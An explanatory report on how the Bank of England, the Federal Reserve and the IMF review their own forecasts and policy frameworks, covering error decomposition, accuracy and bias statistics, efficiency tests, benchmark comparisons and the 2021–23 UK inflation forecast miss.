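# How central banks and the IMF evaluate their own forecasts and policy frameworks

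## Why central banks and the IMF review their own judgement

A central bank is the public institution that manages a country's money, chiefly by setting a short-term interest rate that influences most others. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors its member countries' economies, advises their governments and lends to those that run short of foreign currency. Both have to act on forecasts, and their worst misjudgements tend to become apparent only in rare crises. Since about 2000 they have developed procedures to check their own judgement. Staff compare old forecasts with what happened, outsiders examine the forecasting, the IMF keeps a permanent evaluation office, and the US Federal Reserve reviews its strategy about every five years. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence, who also have to judge dangers that have rarely or never occurred, might be able to adopt some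 of these procedures.

### What the institutions decide

Many central banks practise inflation targeting, which means setting interest rates to bring the yearly rise in consumer prices to an announced figure over the next few years. In the United Kingdom the Government chooses the target, currently 2%, and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) pursues it. The committee decides by majority vote and, according to the Bank's *Monetary policy*, announces a decision eight times a year. Its main tool is Bank Rate, the interest that the Bank pays on overnight deposits from commercial banks. According to the Bank's *About a rate of (general) interest*, a change in Bank Rate, or even an expected change, affects the longer-term rates that households and firms face, asset prices and economic activity, and through these it eventually affects inflation.

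Five of the MPC's nine members are Bank officials. The Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, appoints the other four from outside for renewable three-year terms. Each member has one vote and answers to Parliament for it, as former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke notes in his review for the Bank, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024).

The MPC's American counterpart is the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). The Federal Reserve's *About the FOMC* lists twelve voting members: the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board, the president of the New York Reserve Bank, and four of the other eleven regional presidents, who serve one-year terms in rotation. The committee holds eight regular meetings a year and steers the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. Congress gave it two goals, maximum employment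 and stable prices, and did not rank them, whereas the MPC's instructions put price stability ahead of growth and employment. A judgement on the FOMC's record therefore has to weigh two aims that can conflict.

The IMF advises its member countries, which it calls surveillance, and lends to them, but it does not set interest rates. Its main work on single countries is the Article IV consultation, named after an article of the IMF's charter. Normally once a year, a team of IMF economists visits the country, talks with the government and the central bank, and looks for risks that call for a policy change, according to the IMF's *Bilateral surveillance*. The team then reports to the Executive Board, which represents the member countries, and the Board's views are sent to the national authorities, according to the IMF's *Factual Statements*. Governments are free to ignore the advice. The Bretton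 Woods Project, a watchdog group, argued in *IMF surveillance* (2018) that ignoring it can still harm a country, because the IMF's opinion affects the country's standing with investors and its access to IMF loans. The IMF lends to members with actual or potential balance-of-payments problems, according to its *Section Notes*. A country has such a problem when it cannot earn or borrow enough foreign currency to pay for its imports and debts.

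All of this work depends on forecasts. The Bank of England estimates that a change in interest rates takes 18 to 24 months to have its full effect, so the MPC has to set rates based on where it expects the economy to be by then. The IMF uses forecasts in its twice-yearly *World Economic Outlook*, its advice in Article IV consultations and the design of its loan programmes. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office (here called the IMF evaluation office, since the Bank of England has an office of the same name) pointed out that for some low-income countries the IMF's forecasts are the only ones available. Governments notice when the IMF revises its forecasts. In October 2013 India's finance minister publicly objected that the IMF had cut its forecast of Indian growth from 5.6% to 3.8% since July, and asked what the IMF had learned in that time that his officials did not know.

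### Forecasts and policy frameworks

A forecast is a statement about what some quantity will be at a future date, such as inflation two years from now. Bernanke separates unconditional forecasts, which use everything the forecaster knows, from conditional ones, which apply only if certain assumptions hold. When he reviewed the Bank, the MPC's central forecast (its single main projection) was conditional on the path of interest rates that financial markets expected, and on assumed paths for fiscal policy, exchange rates and commodity prices. These conditioning assumptions make the forecast harder to score later, because the committee need not believe them. Staff and policymakers also adjust model results by judgement, using what they hear from businesses or know about a model's weaknesses.

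A policy framework is the stated goals and strategy that guide an institution's individual decisions. The Federal Reserve sets out its framework in a short public document, the Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy, in which the FOMC explains how it interprets the goals Congress set and how it plans to pursue them. The Federal Reserve's *What is the Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* (2025) dates the first version to January 2012. In that version, the Fed formally adopted a numerical inflation goal for the first time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Revised Monetary Policy Strategy Statement* (2020).

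Anyone can check a forecast of 3% inflation against the published figure for that period. There is no equivalent figure for a policy framework, so reviewers have to judge whether decisions made under it served policy goals better than decisions under an untried alternative would have. A framework can also fail when the forecasts are good, if it commits a committee to reacting too late, and a sound framework can still work despite many bad forecasts.

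### Why the feedback is weak

Bernanke suggests that policymakers treat each forecast as a test of their current understanding of the economy. If a forecast misses by a lot and no unforeseen shock explains it, or if forecasts keep missing in the same direction, they probably need to change something in that understanding. This is sensible advice, but forecasts are a poor test of how well policymakers understand the economy.

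The most damaging errors appear in crises, which are too rare for central banks to learn much from them. Suppose that a country has a 4% chance of a severe crisis in any year, and that better policy would halve this to 2%. The chance of ten years without a crisis is about 66% under the worse policy and 82% under the better one, so ten quiet years reveal very little about which policy the central bank is following. The IMF's evaluation office found a similar problem in real data. Averaged over all member countries between 1990 and 2011, the IMF's forecasts were too high for growth and too low for inflation, but the large overpredictions of growth clustered in recessions and crises, and the office found no substantial bias outside those episodes. Whether the forecasters look too optimistic therefore depends heavily on which years are in the sample.

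Lags make it hard to link a decision to its result. A rate change takes 18 to 24 months to have its full effect, and in that time the MPC makes another 12 to 16 decisions, whose effects mix with those of the first. An outside member who serves a single three-year term will see the full effect only of decisions made in its first 12 to 18 months. The length of the lag is also uncertain. In *Expectations, lags, and the transmission of monetary policy*, a speech she gave as an MPC member, Catherine Mann (2023) called the usual figure "a sort of folk wisdom" and set out to re-examine it. A reviewer who does not know how long policy takes to work cannot be sure which decision to credit or blame for this year's inflation.

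The deeper problem is that policymakers act on the forecast, and by acting they change the thing forecast. Take a central bank with a 2% target whose staff expect inflation of 5% in two years' time if interest rates stay where they are. The committee raises rates, and two years later inflation is 2%. The forecast error is the outturn (the value that inflation actually took) minus the forecast, here 2 − 5 = −3 percentage points. That looks like a bad miss. But the error has three parts:

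forecast error = *m* + *p* + *s*

Here *m* is the staff's mistake about where inflation was heading at unchanged interest rates, *p* is the effect of the rate rise, and *s* is the effect of later, unforeseeable shocks. If *m* and *s* are zero and *p* is −3, the forecast was right and the rate rise did what the committee wanted. If *m* is −2 and *p* is −1, inflation was heading for only 3%, and the bank reached its target because it had overestimated both how high inflation would be without a rate rise and how much the rise would lower it. If energy prices collapsed, *s* might account for the whole −3. The reviewer observes only the total of −3, which is consistent with all three explanations.

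An accurate forecast is open to the same doubt. Suppose the staff forecast 5% inflation, the committee raises rates, and inflation still comes out at 5%. The forecast error is zero, so a scorecard of forecasts would count this as a perfect result. But if the rate rise lowered inflation by two points, inflation would have reached 7% without it. In that case the staff underestimated the inflation the committee faced by two points, and the committee raised rates too little, leaving inflation three points above its 2% target.

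In *Why have interest rates gone up in the UK?* (2026), updated on 5 November, the Bank of England reported that inflation had reached 3.5% in September after war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices. It expected inflation of about 5% by mid-2027 and had raised Bank Rate to 4%. If inflation turns out to be 3% next summer, higher interest rates will probably explain only part of the difference, because they usually take time to affect inflation. Energy prices would be another likely cause, but the inflation figure alone will not show how much each contributed.

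Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. According to Bernanke, central banks publish forecasts partly to bring the decisions of households, firms and investors into line with the bank's view. People who trust the bank to return inflation to target may ask for smaller pay rises, and inflation then falls partly because they believed the forecast.

Collecting more forecasts adds limited evidence because the forecasts overlap. Every quarter the MPC forecasts three years ahead, so each new forecast shares eleven of its twelve quarters with the one before. In twelve years the committee produces 48 forecasts, but at most four of them cover periods that don't overlap. Forecasts from other central banks add some cases, though these are far from independent. Bernanke compared the Bank with six other central banks and found that their errors in the years after the pandemic were large and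 correlated, which he took as a sign that global shocks had outweighed local causes.

Evidence from old cases also becomes a less reliable guide as the economy changes. The Federal Reserve notes in its *Q&As* on the 2025 review that the FOMC faced low inflation and interest rates near their effective lower bound before its 2019–2020 review, then higher inflation and higher rates over the next five years.

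### Four forms of review

The easiest check is for an institution's own staff to score its forecasts. Policymakers or senior managers request this, usually as a routine exercise. Forecasters, or colleagues from a nearby team, compare old projections with actual outcomes, and the results go to the policy committee and sometimes to the public. Staff know the models and can repeat the work every quarter, but they are judging their own work and that of their superiors.

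A commissioned outsider has less to lose than an insider from reaching an unwelcome conclusion. At the Bank of England, the Court of Directors, which is the Bank's governing board, commissioned Bernanke's review. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Office supported his work, and he reported to the Court in a report that was also made public. However, the commissioning body still decides what the reviewer may examine, and an outsider cannot easily check what happened to the advice once the review is over.

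The IMF avoids part of this problem by having a permanent evaluation office, which chooses its own subjects and does not need to be invited. The office's staff and consultants carry out the evaluations, and the Executive Board discusses the reports alongside a response from the IMF's management. In *Recurring Issues from a Decade of Evaluation* (2014), the office counted 20 reports from its first 12 years, covering surveillance, lending, and the training and technical help the IMF gives its members.

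The Federal Reserve holds scheduled framework reviews, which cover its strategy as well as the forecasts made under it. The FOMC commissions and conducts each review, receives the result and publishes it as a revised statement. Outsiders contribute through public meetings, called Fed Listens, and a research conference, as the Federal Reserve sets out in *2025 Review* (2025), but the committee's members decide what to change. The process is hardly independent, but it has the advantage of a fixed timetable. The FOMC said in 2020 that it would repeat the review roughly every five years, in a statement recorded in the Federal Reserve's *Review of Monetary Policy Strategy, Tools, and Communications*, so a review can start without anyone having to admit a failure.

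Actual reviews often mix these forms. The IMF regularly commissions outside studies of its forecast accuracy, and its evaluation office has then examined how well the IMF uses them. The newest mixed review is at the Federal Reserve. Kevin Warsh, who became chair in May 2026 and had reviewed the Bank of England's communications in 2014, announced five task forces at his first press conference, as Zawya reported in *Warsh kicks off Fed chief era with sweeping review as rates remain unchanged* (2026). According to the Federal Reserve's *Task forces* (2026), outside advisers co-lead them, Fed staff support them, and the FOMC receives their findings. They cover communications, the balance sheet, data, productivity and jobs, and the Fed's understanding of inflation. American Banker, in *Fed announces membership of monetary policy task forces*, expected recommendations by the end of the year.

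Warsh has also set aside one of the eight FOMC meetings in 2027 and two in 2028 for strategy alone, with no vote on interest rates, as The Standard reported in *Fed's Warsh announces changes in how future FOMC meetings will go* (2026). The first will be in October 2027, according to Central Banking's *Fed designates October 2027 for its first 'strategy-only' meeting* (2026). It is unclear how these meetings will fit with the five-yearly review.

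### Chronology of the main cases

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | The IMF establishes its evaluation office | IMF evaluation office |
| January 2012 | The FOMC first publishes its statement of goals and strategy | Federal Reserve |
| 2012 | David Stockton reviews the Bank of England's forecasting | Bernanke |
| 2014 | Kevin Warsh reviews the Bank of England's communications | Bernanke |
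| 2014 | The IMF evaluation office reports on the IMF's forecasts | IMF evaluation office |
| 2015 | The Bank's evaluation office reviews the Bank's forecasting | Bernanke |
| July 2019 | The FOMC begins discussing its first framework review | Federal Reserve |
| 27 August 2020 | The FOMC releases a revised statement | Federal Reserve |
| July 2023 | The Court of the Bank of England announces the Bernanke review | Bernanke |
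| 12 April 2024 | The Bank publishes the Bernanke review | Bernanke |
| January 2025 | The FOMC begins discussing its second framework review | Federal Reserve |
| 22 August 2025 | The FOMC releases a second revised statement | Federal Reserve |
| June 2026 | Warsh announces the Federal Reserve's five task forces | Zawya |
| October 2027 (planned) | The FOMC holds its first meeting on strategy alone | Central Banking |

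## Measuring the accuracy, bias and efficiency of forecasts

Staff study their forecast errors as a group to learn how large the errors are (accuracy), whether the forecasts tend to be too high or too low (bias), and whether the forecasters could have avoided some errors with information they already had (efficiency). The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), the first of a planned series, applies all three measures to the 43 quarterly forecasts from February 2015 to August 2025. It covers forecasts of inflation, growth in total output (GDP), wage growth and the unemployment rate for the current quarter and one, two and three years ahead.

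### From forecast to forecast error

Statistics offices revise many of their figures for years, so staff have to archive each forecast with its data vintage, the statistics as they stood on the day of the forecast. Otherwise a reviewer might blame forecasters in 2022 for ignoring GDP figures that came out in 2024. The archive also lets staff work out what a rival model would have predicted from the same data. The Bank's archive holds about two million records, according to *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the Forecast Evaluation Report.

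Staff then choose which published version of the data to treat as the outturn. Britain's Office for National Statistics revises GDP and wages, but not consumer price inflation. Where it can, the Bank uses the figure available three years after first publication, and otherwise the latest one. After three years, the statistics office has reconciled its different estimates of GDP at least twice. Waiting longer might improve the data further, but it would also make it more likely that the office had changed its definitions, so that the outturn no longer measured what staff had forecast.

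For GDP, the choice between first and later official figures can change whether forecasts look accurate. Measured against the first figures, the Bank's estimates since August 2021 of growth over the year to the current quarter have had an average error of zero and a typical error of 0.5 percentage points. Measured against the later figures, the average error is 0.9 points and the typical error is 1.4 points, because the first figures were too low.

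The Bank of England has published its data and the code for its statistical tests as a free software package, so outsiders can check how much such choices matter. The package's documentation, *Forecast Evaluation Methodology*, gives three years as the default.

The table shows the errors (outturn minus forecast) in nine of the Bank's one-year-ahead inflation forecasts, using figures from Abiry and colleagues. The Bank seasonally adjusts these figures, so they differ slightly from the official ones.

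| Date of forecast | Quarter forecast | Forecast (%) | Outturn (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 2022 Q4 | 3.40 | 10.78 | 7.38 |
| February 2022 | 2023 Q1 | 5.21 | 10.26 | 5.05 |
| May 2022 | 2023 Q2 | 6.65 | 8.34 | 1.69 |
| August 2022 | 2023 Q3 | 9.52 | 6.70 | −2.82 |
| November 2022 | 2023 Q4 | 5.20 | 4.21 | −0.99 |
| February 2023 | 2024 Q1 | 3.01 | 3.59 | 0.58 |
| May 2023 | 2024 Q2 | 3.38 | 2.04 | −1.34 |
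| August 2023 | 2024 Q3 | 2.78 | 2.03 | −0.75 |
| November 2023 | 2024 Q4 | 3.13 | 2.48 | −0.65 |

### Accuracy and bias

The usual measure of accuracy is the root mean squared error (RMSE). Staff square each error, average the squares and take the square root:

RMSE = √[(*e*₁² + *e*₂² + … + *e*ₙ²) / *n*]

Here *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are the *n* forecast errors. For the nine errors in the table, the RMSE is 3.2 points. The mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them, is 2.4 points. The RMSE is higher because squaring gives large errors more weight, and the first error, 7.38 points, makes up more than half of the sum of squares.

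To test for bias, staff fit a very simple regression:

*e*ₜ = *β* + *u*ₜ

The estimate of *β* is the average error, and *u*ₜ is whatever remains of each error. Staff divide the estimate by its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone could move it, to judge whether the average differs from zero by more than luck would explain. A positive *β* means that the forecasts were too low on average. The regression is a special case of one that the economists Mincer and Zarnowitz proposed in 1969:

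outturn = *a* + *b* × forecast + *u*

With a good forecast, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. If *b* is 0.5, outturns moved only half as much as the forecasts did, and less extreme forecasts would have been more accurate.

The Bank of England reports these results for the years before and after the worst of the pandemic:

| Forecast | RMSE, 2015–19 | Average error, 2015–19 | RMSE, 2022–25 | Average error, 2022–25 |
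|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one year ahead | 0.6 | −0.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Inflation, two years ahead | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| GDP growth, one year ahead | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| GDP growth, two years ahead | 0.6 | −0.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Wage growth, one year ahead | 0.9 | −0.5 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Wage growth, two years ahead | 1.2 | −0.8 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Unemployment rate, one year ahead | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
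| Unemployment rate, two years ahead | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

The typical one-year inflation error was about six times as large in the later period. To see how much of this came from forecasts that were too low on average, one can split the mean squared error into two parts:

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

These calculations use the Bank's rounded figures. For one-year-ahead inflation forecasts in 2022–25, the squared average error is 1.9² = 3.6 and the mean squared error is 3.7² = 13.7, so bias accounts for about a quarter of the total. For two-year-ahead forecasts, the figures are 3.9² = 15.2 and 4.9² = 24.0, so bias accounts for over three fifths. Adding 3.9 points to every two-year forecast would have lowered the RMSE from 4.9 to about 3.0, while adding 1.9 points to every one-year forecast would have lowered it only from 3.7 to about 3.2. The one-year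 forecasts were far too low as inflation rose and then often too high as it fell, so no constant correction would have helped much.

The error in the unemployment forecasts is smaller but more persistent. In 2015–19, before the pandemic and the energy shock, the Bank overpredicted unemployment two years ahead by 0.8 points on average, and bias made up most of the squared error. In 2015, the Bank's evaluation office had found the same tendency in earlier forecasts. Because two separate evaluations found this error, one of them covering quiet years, the case for correcting it seems clearer than the case for correcting the much larger inflation miss.

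### Efficiency

A forecast is weakly efficient if the forecasters could not have improved it by using their own past forecasts. The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression is one test of this, since a forecaster who found that *a* was not 0 or *b* was not 1 could use the estimates to adjust the next forecast.

The economist William Nordhaus suggested in 1987 that reviewers should also look at revisions. Each quarter the Bank updates its forecast for, say, inflation at the end of next year. If the staff use all their information each time, only news will change the forecast, and nobody can predict news. One revision should therefore tell us nothing about the next. If cuts tend to follow cuts, the forecasters are probably absorbing bad news too slowly. Abiry and colleagues test this by regressing the final revision before the outturn on the five revisions that preceded it:

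*r*₀ = *a* + *b*₁*r*₁ + *b*₂*r*₂ + … + *b*₅*r*₅ + *u*

Here *r*₀ is the final revision and *r*₁ to *r*₅ are the earlier ones, counting backwards. Under weak efficiency, *b*₁ to *b*₅ are all zero.

A related regression compares the latest revision with the error that remained after it:

forecast error = *a* + *b* × revision + *u*

Suppose the staff cut an inflation forecast by one point and the new forecast still turns out too high. The revision and the error are then both negative, which pushes *b* above zero and suggests that the staff cut too little. A negative *b* suggests that they overreact.

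The Bank ran eight such tests on each variable, across different horizons. At the usual 5% significance level, the unemployment forecasts failed seven of them and the inflation forecasts failed only one, the rescaling test at three years. The results for GDP and wage growth were in between. The inflation forecasts may still be inefficient, because tests on so few forecasts can easily miss an inefficiency. In the regression of errors on revisions for inflation eight quarters ahead, the estimate of *b* is −1.5, with a standard error of 2.5. The true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −6 to +3, a range that includes both strong overreaction and strong underreaction.

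Strong efficiency is a harder standard, which a forecast meets only if no information available at the time could have improved it. Nobody can list all of that information, so in practice staff check pairs of variables. In *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England*, Kanngiesser and Willems (2024) found that the MPC's forecasts since 2011 had tended to underestimate how much real wage growth raises inflation. Such findings help modellers by pointing them to a particular relationship. The Bank treats them as indicative only, because the results change with the sample period and a two-variable regression can pick up the influence of a third variable.

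### Comparison with rival forecasts

An RMSE of 3.7 points is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate other forecasts could have been. The Bank therefore compared its forecasts with four benchmarks. The first is an autoregressive model, which predicts a variable only from its own recent values. The second is a Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR), a larger statistical model with 20 variables. The third is COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model, run without staff judgement, and the fourth is the average of a survey of outside forecasters. At each date, staff re-estimated the models using only the data available then.

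The comparison divides the rival's RMSE by the Bank's, so a number above 1 means that the Bank was more accurate. To decide whether such a gap is more than luck, staff use a test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. For each forecast they calculate the difference in loss:

*d* = *L*(rival's error) − *L*(Bank's error)

*L* is the cost that the reviewer assigns to an error, usually its square. The test statistic is then

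DM = average of *d* / standard error of that average

If the two forecasts are equally accurate, DM will lie between about −2 and 2 in 95% of large samples. Small samples need wider limits.

These are the ratios for inflation and unemployment over 2015–25:

| Rival forecast | Current quarter | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation: autoregressive model | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
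| Inflation: BVAR | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Inflation: COMPASS | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Inflation: outside forecasters | – | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment: autoregressive model | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Unemployment: outside forecasters | – | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In the Bank of England's own table of forecast errors over the decade, a model using only past unemployment had about a third of the Bank's RMSE for unemployment in the current quarter and 20% less one year ahead. This contradicts the conclusion in the Bank's summary that "none of the alternative forecasts considered would have outperformed the Bank's forecasts". The table does support the Bank's narrower claim, made elsewhere, that no single alternative beats it systematically, since the same model did worse than the Bank at two and three years.

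The Bank partly blames its forecast errors on the furlough scheme, under which the Government paid the wages of workers idled by the pandemic. The Government kept changing the scheme's end date, and the forecasts had taken each announced date as given. The errors in forecasts for the current quarter support this explanation. Their RMSE was 0.8 points over the whole decade but only 0.2 in both 2015–19 and 2022–25. By rough arithmetic, the eight forecasts made in 2020 and 2021 produced more than nine tenths of the total squared error. The furlough scheme explains less of the error in forecasts one year ahead, because their RMSE was 0.6 in 2015–19 and 0.7 in 2022–25.

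COMPASS also did slightly better than the Bank on inflation two and three years ahead. The comparison somewhat favours COMPASS, however, so it does not establish that the staff's judgement made the forecasts worse. The Bank only adopted this version of COMPASS in February 2025, after improving its treatment of energy in light of the recent price shock. The staff also gave it the Bank's own near-term forecasts to start from. Without such inputs, its ratios rise to 1.02 and 1.05, according to Abiry and colleagues.

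Some of the Bank's large advantages over the autoregressive model also overstate its forecasting skill, because its staff can use monthly figures and surveys to estimate inflation in the current quarter, while the model uses only quarterly data. Outside forecasters have much the same information as the staff, and the Bank's inflation forecasts are barely more accurate than theirs.

A list of four rivals also leaves out better methods that forecasters might have used. Abiry and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Jennifer Castle and her co-authors used successive forecast errors to detect breaks in the inflation trend as they happened. Castle's team found that forecasts adjusted this way could have been more accurate than the Bank's after the pandemic. Such a method is easier to design once the break is known, but the result makes it hard to treat the Bank's record as the best achievable.

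Coroneo (2025) reached a similar overall conclusion about inflation in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, which covers 2014 to 2023. She compared the Bank's forecasts with those of an autoregressive model and a random walk, which predicts that inflation will stay where it is. The Bank was more accurate in almost every comparison, but how many of the differences were statistically significant depended on the loss function, especially in 2019–23. With absolute errors, the Bank significantly beat the random walk at every horizon in those years, and the autoregressive model up to a year ahead. With squared errors, fewer differences were significant, probably because a few huge misses in 2022 dominate the average.

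She also compared the Bank's forecasts with those of about 30 professional forecasters whom the Treasury surveys. The two were statistically indistinguishable, except that the Bank did significantly better at four quarters if overpredicting inflation was counted as worse than underpredicting it. A central bank may well care more about one kind of error than the other, and a forecaster with such preferences can look biased in a standard test while doing what the policymakers want.

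### Few independent errors and one-sided shocks

The MPC's forecasts overlap, so both evaluations have less independent evidence than they have forecasts. Coroneo found that consecutive errors in the eight-quarter inflation forecasts had a correlation of 0.93 in 2019–23, so each new error added little information. Because she had only 20 observations for this period, she required a DM statistic beyond ±2.57, instead of ±1.96, for significance at the 5% level. The Bank of England has only five three-year errors from its forecasts since August 2021. All five forecasts include the two years from August 2022 to August 2024, so they are closer to one observation than to five.

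As with the IMF's growth forecasts, the measured bias depends on which years are in the sample. The Bank's one-year inflation forecasts were too low by 1.9 points on average in 2022–25, and by 1.3 points when the sample covers forecasts from August 2021 onwards. The last eight forecasts in the table of errors above, from February 2022 to November 2023, were too low by only 0.1 points on average. Adding the November 2021 forecast raises this to 0.9. A note in the Forecast Evaluation Report describes the 2022–25 sample as forecasts from February 2022 onwards, but the average error can only be 1.9 if the sample also includes forecasts made in 2021 for inflation in 2022.

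A run of large shocks in one direction can look like bias. In Coroneo's figures for 2019–23, the Bank's four-quarter forecasts were too low by 1.36 points on average, but more than half were too high (the median error was −0.20). In 2022–25, the autoregressive model's average two-year inflation error was 3.9 points, the same as the Bank's. The model only extrapolates from past inflation, so wishful thinking at the Bank is unlikely to explain the miss. The error may still have been avoidable, because the model and the staff may both have been slow to adjust when inflation began to behave differently.

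Two real biases can also cancel each other out. The Bank overpredicted wage growth before the pandemic and underpredicted it afterwards, so a single average for the whole decade understates both problems. Abiry and colleagues therefore recalculate the bias over a moving window of 16 quarters. Repeating a test this often will produce some significant results by chance, so they use a fluctuation test, which requires stronger evidence from each window. They still found significant bias in both directions in wage forecasts one and two years ahead.

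### Recessions

Average errors are also a poor guide to how well forecasters predict turning points, because most years do not contain one. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) studied growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as a calendar year in which output fell, and counted 153 in 1,306 country-years. Their main source was Consensus Forecasts, which averages the predictions of private forecasters.

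| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

In April of the year before, the forecasters were right about whether there would be a recession in 1,150 of the 1,306 cases, or 88%. Never predicting a recession would have been right in 1,153. A high overall accuracy rate can therefore hide an almost complete failure to predict recessions. The IMF's forecasts had much the same record. According to a column on VoxEU, a site for economists' commentary, forecasters had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008–09, during the global financial crisis, by the end of the preceding year.

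The forecasters noticed that something was wrong but changed their numbers too slowly. An and colleagues ran a version of the Nordhaus test and found that when private forecasters cut their growth forecast by one percentage point between October and April, they cut it by another 0.35 points on average by the following October. In recession years they revised faster and this smoothing was no longer statistically significant, but their forecasts still lagged well behind events.

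Forecasters may miss recessions because they lack timely data or models that can generate large swings, because they fear that a false alarm would damage their reputation more than a correct warning would help it, or because they are reluctant to give up their earlier views. An and colleagues do not settle which of these reasons is right, but two of their findings help narrow them down. Leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis hardly changes the results, so surprise crises are not the whole explanation. Forecasters also miss booms: even in December of a boom year, their growth forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low. Poor information or slow updating could explain that, but optimism or fear of a false alarm would not.

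Some of the failure may come from asking forecasters for a single number. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance of recession can reasonably publish a central forecast of growth, and will be marked wrong if a recession comes. To test this forecaster fairly, a reviewer would need to know the probability and check whether recessions followed about 30% of such warnings. The Bank of England's Forecast Evaluation Report scored only the most likely path for each variable. It left out the Bank's fan charts, which show the range of outcomes the MPC considered possible and how likely it thought they were.

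## Separating unforeseeable shocks from faulty models and assumptions

A forecast that assumes the wrong gas price can miss badly even if its model is sound. To check for this, staff at the Bank of England rerun the old forecast with the gas prices that actually occurred and see how much of the error disappears. Economists at the IMF and the Bank have also tested whether forecasts of one variable, such as wage growth, predict the errors in forecasts of another, such as inflation. If they do, the forecasters have probably misjudged how the two are connected.

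### Rerunning an old forecast

Alan Taylor (2026), in *Central reservations*, a speech he gave as a member of the MPC, writes a forecast as *f*(*D*; *M*). Here *D* stands for the conditioning assumptions, such as the paths of gas prices and interest rates, and *M* for the models that turn them into a forecast. Judgement can count as part of *M*. If *D*₀ is the set of assumed paths and *D*₁ the set of actual ones, the forecast error has two parts:

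outturn − *f*(*D*₀; *M*) = [*f*(*D*₁; *M*) − *f*(*D*₀; *M*)] + [outturn − *f*(*D*₁; *M*)]

Rerunning a forecast with the actual values of its assumptions separates the error caused by wrong assumptions from the rest. Suppose the Bank forecasts inflation of 3%, the outturn is 8%, and a rerun with actual gas prices gives 6%. The gas price assumption then caused three percentage points of the error. The other two could come from a faulty model, a poor judgement, or a shock to something outside the list of assumptions, such as a shortage of workers. Staff cannot distinguish these causes from the rerun alone, so they need further evidence, for example from another model or from the prices of particular goods.

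The split between shocks and model errors also depends on which model staff use to rerun the forecast. The models in use at the time show what the Bank would have predicted with better inputs. If staff instead use a model they have improved since then, the rerun shows what the Bank would predict today, and they may attribute to unexpected gas prices an error that came from a weakness in the old model.

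### The August 2021 forecast

In August 2021 the Bank expected inflation to peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and return gradually towards 2% by the end of 2023. Instead it reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, which was 8.2 points above the forecast. The Bank had assumed a gas price for the third quarter of 2022 that was 77% below the actual one, so gas cost more than four times as much as assumed. In its Forecast Evaluation Report, the Bank gives these estimates of what caused the error at the peak:

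| Source of the error | Points | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Energy prices | about 4 | Actual energy prices, run through a model published in 2025 |
| Global export prices, usual effect | almost 1 | Actual export prices, run through the 2021 models |
| Global export prices, additional effect | about 2 | Staff estimate from the breakdown of inflation |
| Remainder | about 1 | The total of 8.2 minus the rows above |

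The Bank concludes that energy and other global factors broadly account for the peak error, but this does not mean that its staff in 2021 would have forecast inflation of nearly 10% if they had known the future path of world prices. The figure for energy comes from the 2025 version of COMPASS, which already reflects the lessons of the price shock. The Bank also ran the actual paths of its conditioning variables through the 2021 models, but that exercise combined energy with interest rates, the exchange rate and fiscal policy.

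The two additional points from export prices are also partly a modelling error. The Bank normally assumes that a rise in foreign export prices reaches British consumers slowly and only in part. In 2021–23, more of the rise reached them, and sooner. The Bank suggests this happened because costs rose for almost all companies at once, some goods were scarce, and demand was strong enough for firms to raise their prices. The two points are "global" because the pressure began abroad, but a forecaster who knew the exact path of export prices and applied the usual assumption would still have missed them.

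The remainder is probably larger than one point, because interest rates also rose more than expected. In August 2021 markets expected Bank Rate to rise by 0.45 points, but by September 2023 the MPC had raised it by 5.15 points. Any effect these increases had by late 2022 held inflation down, so other forces must have pushed it up by more than the table shows. Firms and households may react more strongly to rising prices when inflation is already high. The Bank's core models could not capture this because they are linear, so a shock twice as large has exactly twice the effect.

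The energy shock began before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Bank attributes much of the shock to the invasion, but it also reports that gas prices rose by over 600% in the year to January 2022. The invasion, even if nobody could have foreseen it, therefore explains only part of the rise.

Energy prices explain even less of why inflation then stayed high. Two-year inflation forecasts made since August 2021 have been too low by nearly 2 percentage points on average, and most of the error remained when staff reran them with the actual conditioning paths. Energy prices fell by more than the Bank had assumed in its forecasts from November 2021 to August 2022, which should have left inflation below the forecasts. Global export prices explain a little more. Staff had expected them to fall for longer than they did, which added about 0.5 percentage points to the average two-year error.

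The Bank's main explanation for the persistence of inflation is second-round effects. Higher inflation leads workers to expect further price rises and to win higher pay, which raises firms' costs and then their prices. A British version of a model by Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard suggests that these effects added nearly 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023. The MPC had used judgement to adjust its forecasts for these effects, which made its errors smaller on average but did not remove them. There may also have been lasting changes in how firms set prices and how workers bargain. The Bank has not established how much each of these contributed, so it still has no firm explanation for much of the persistence.

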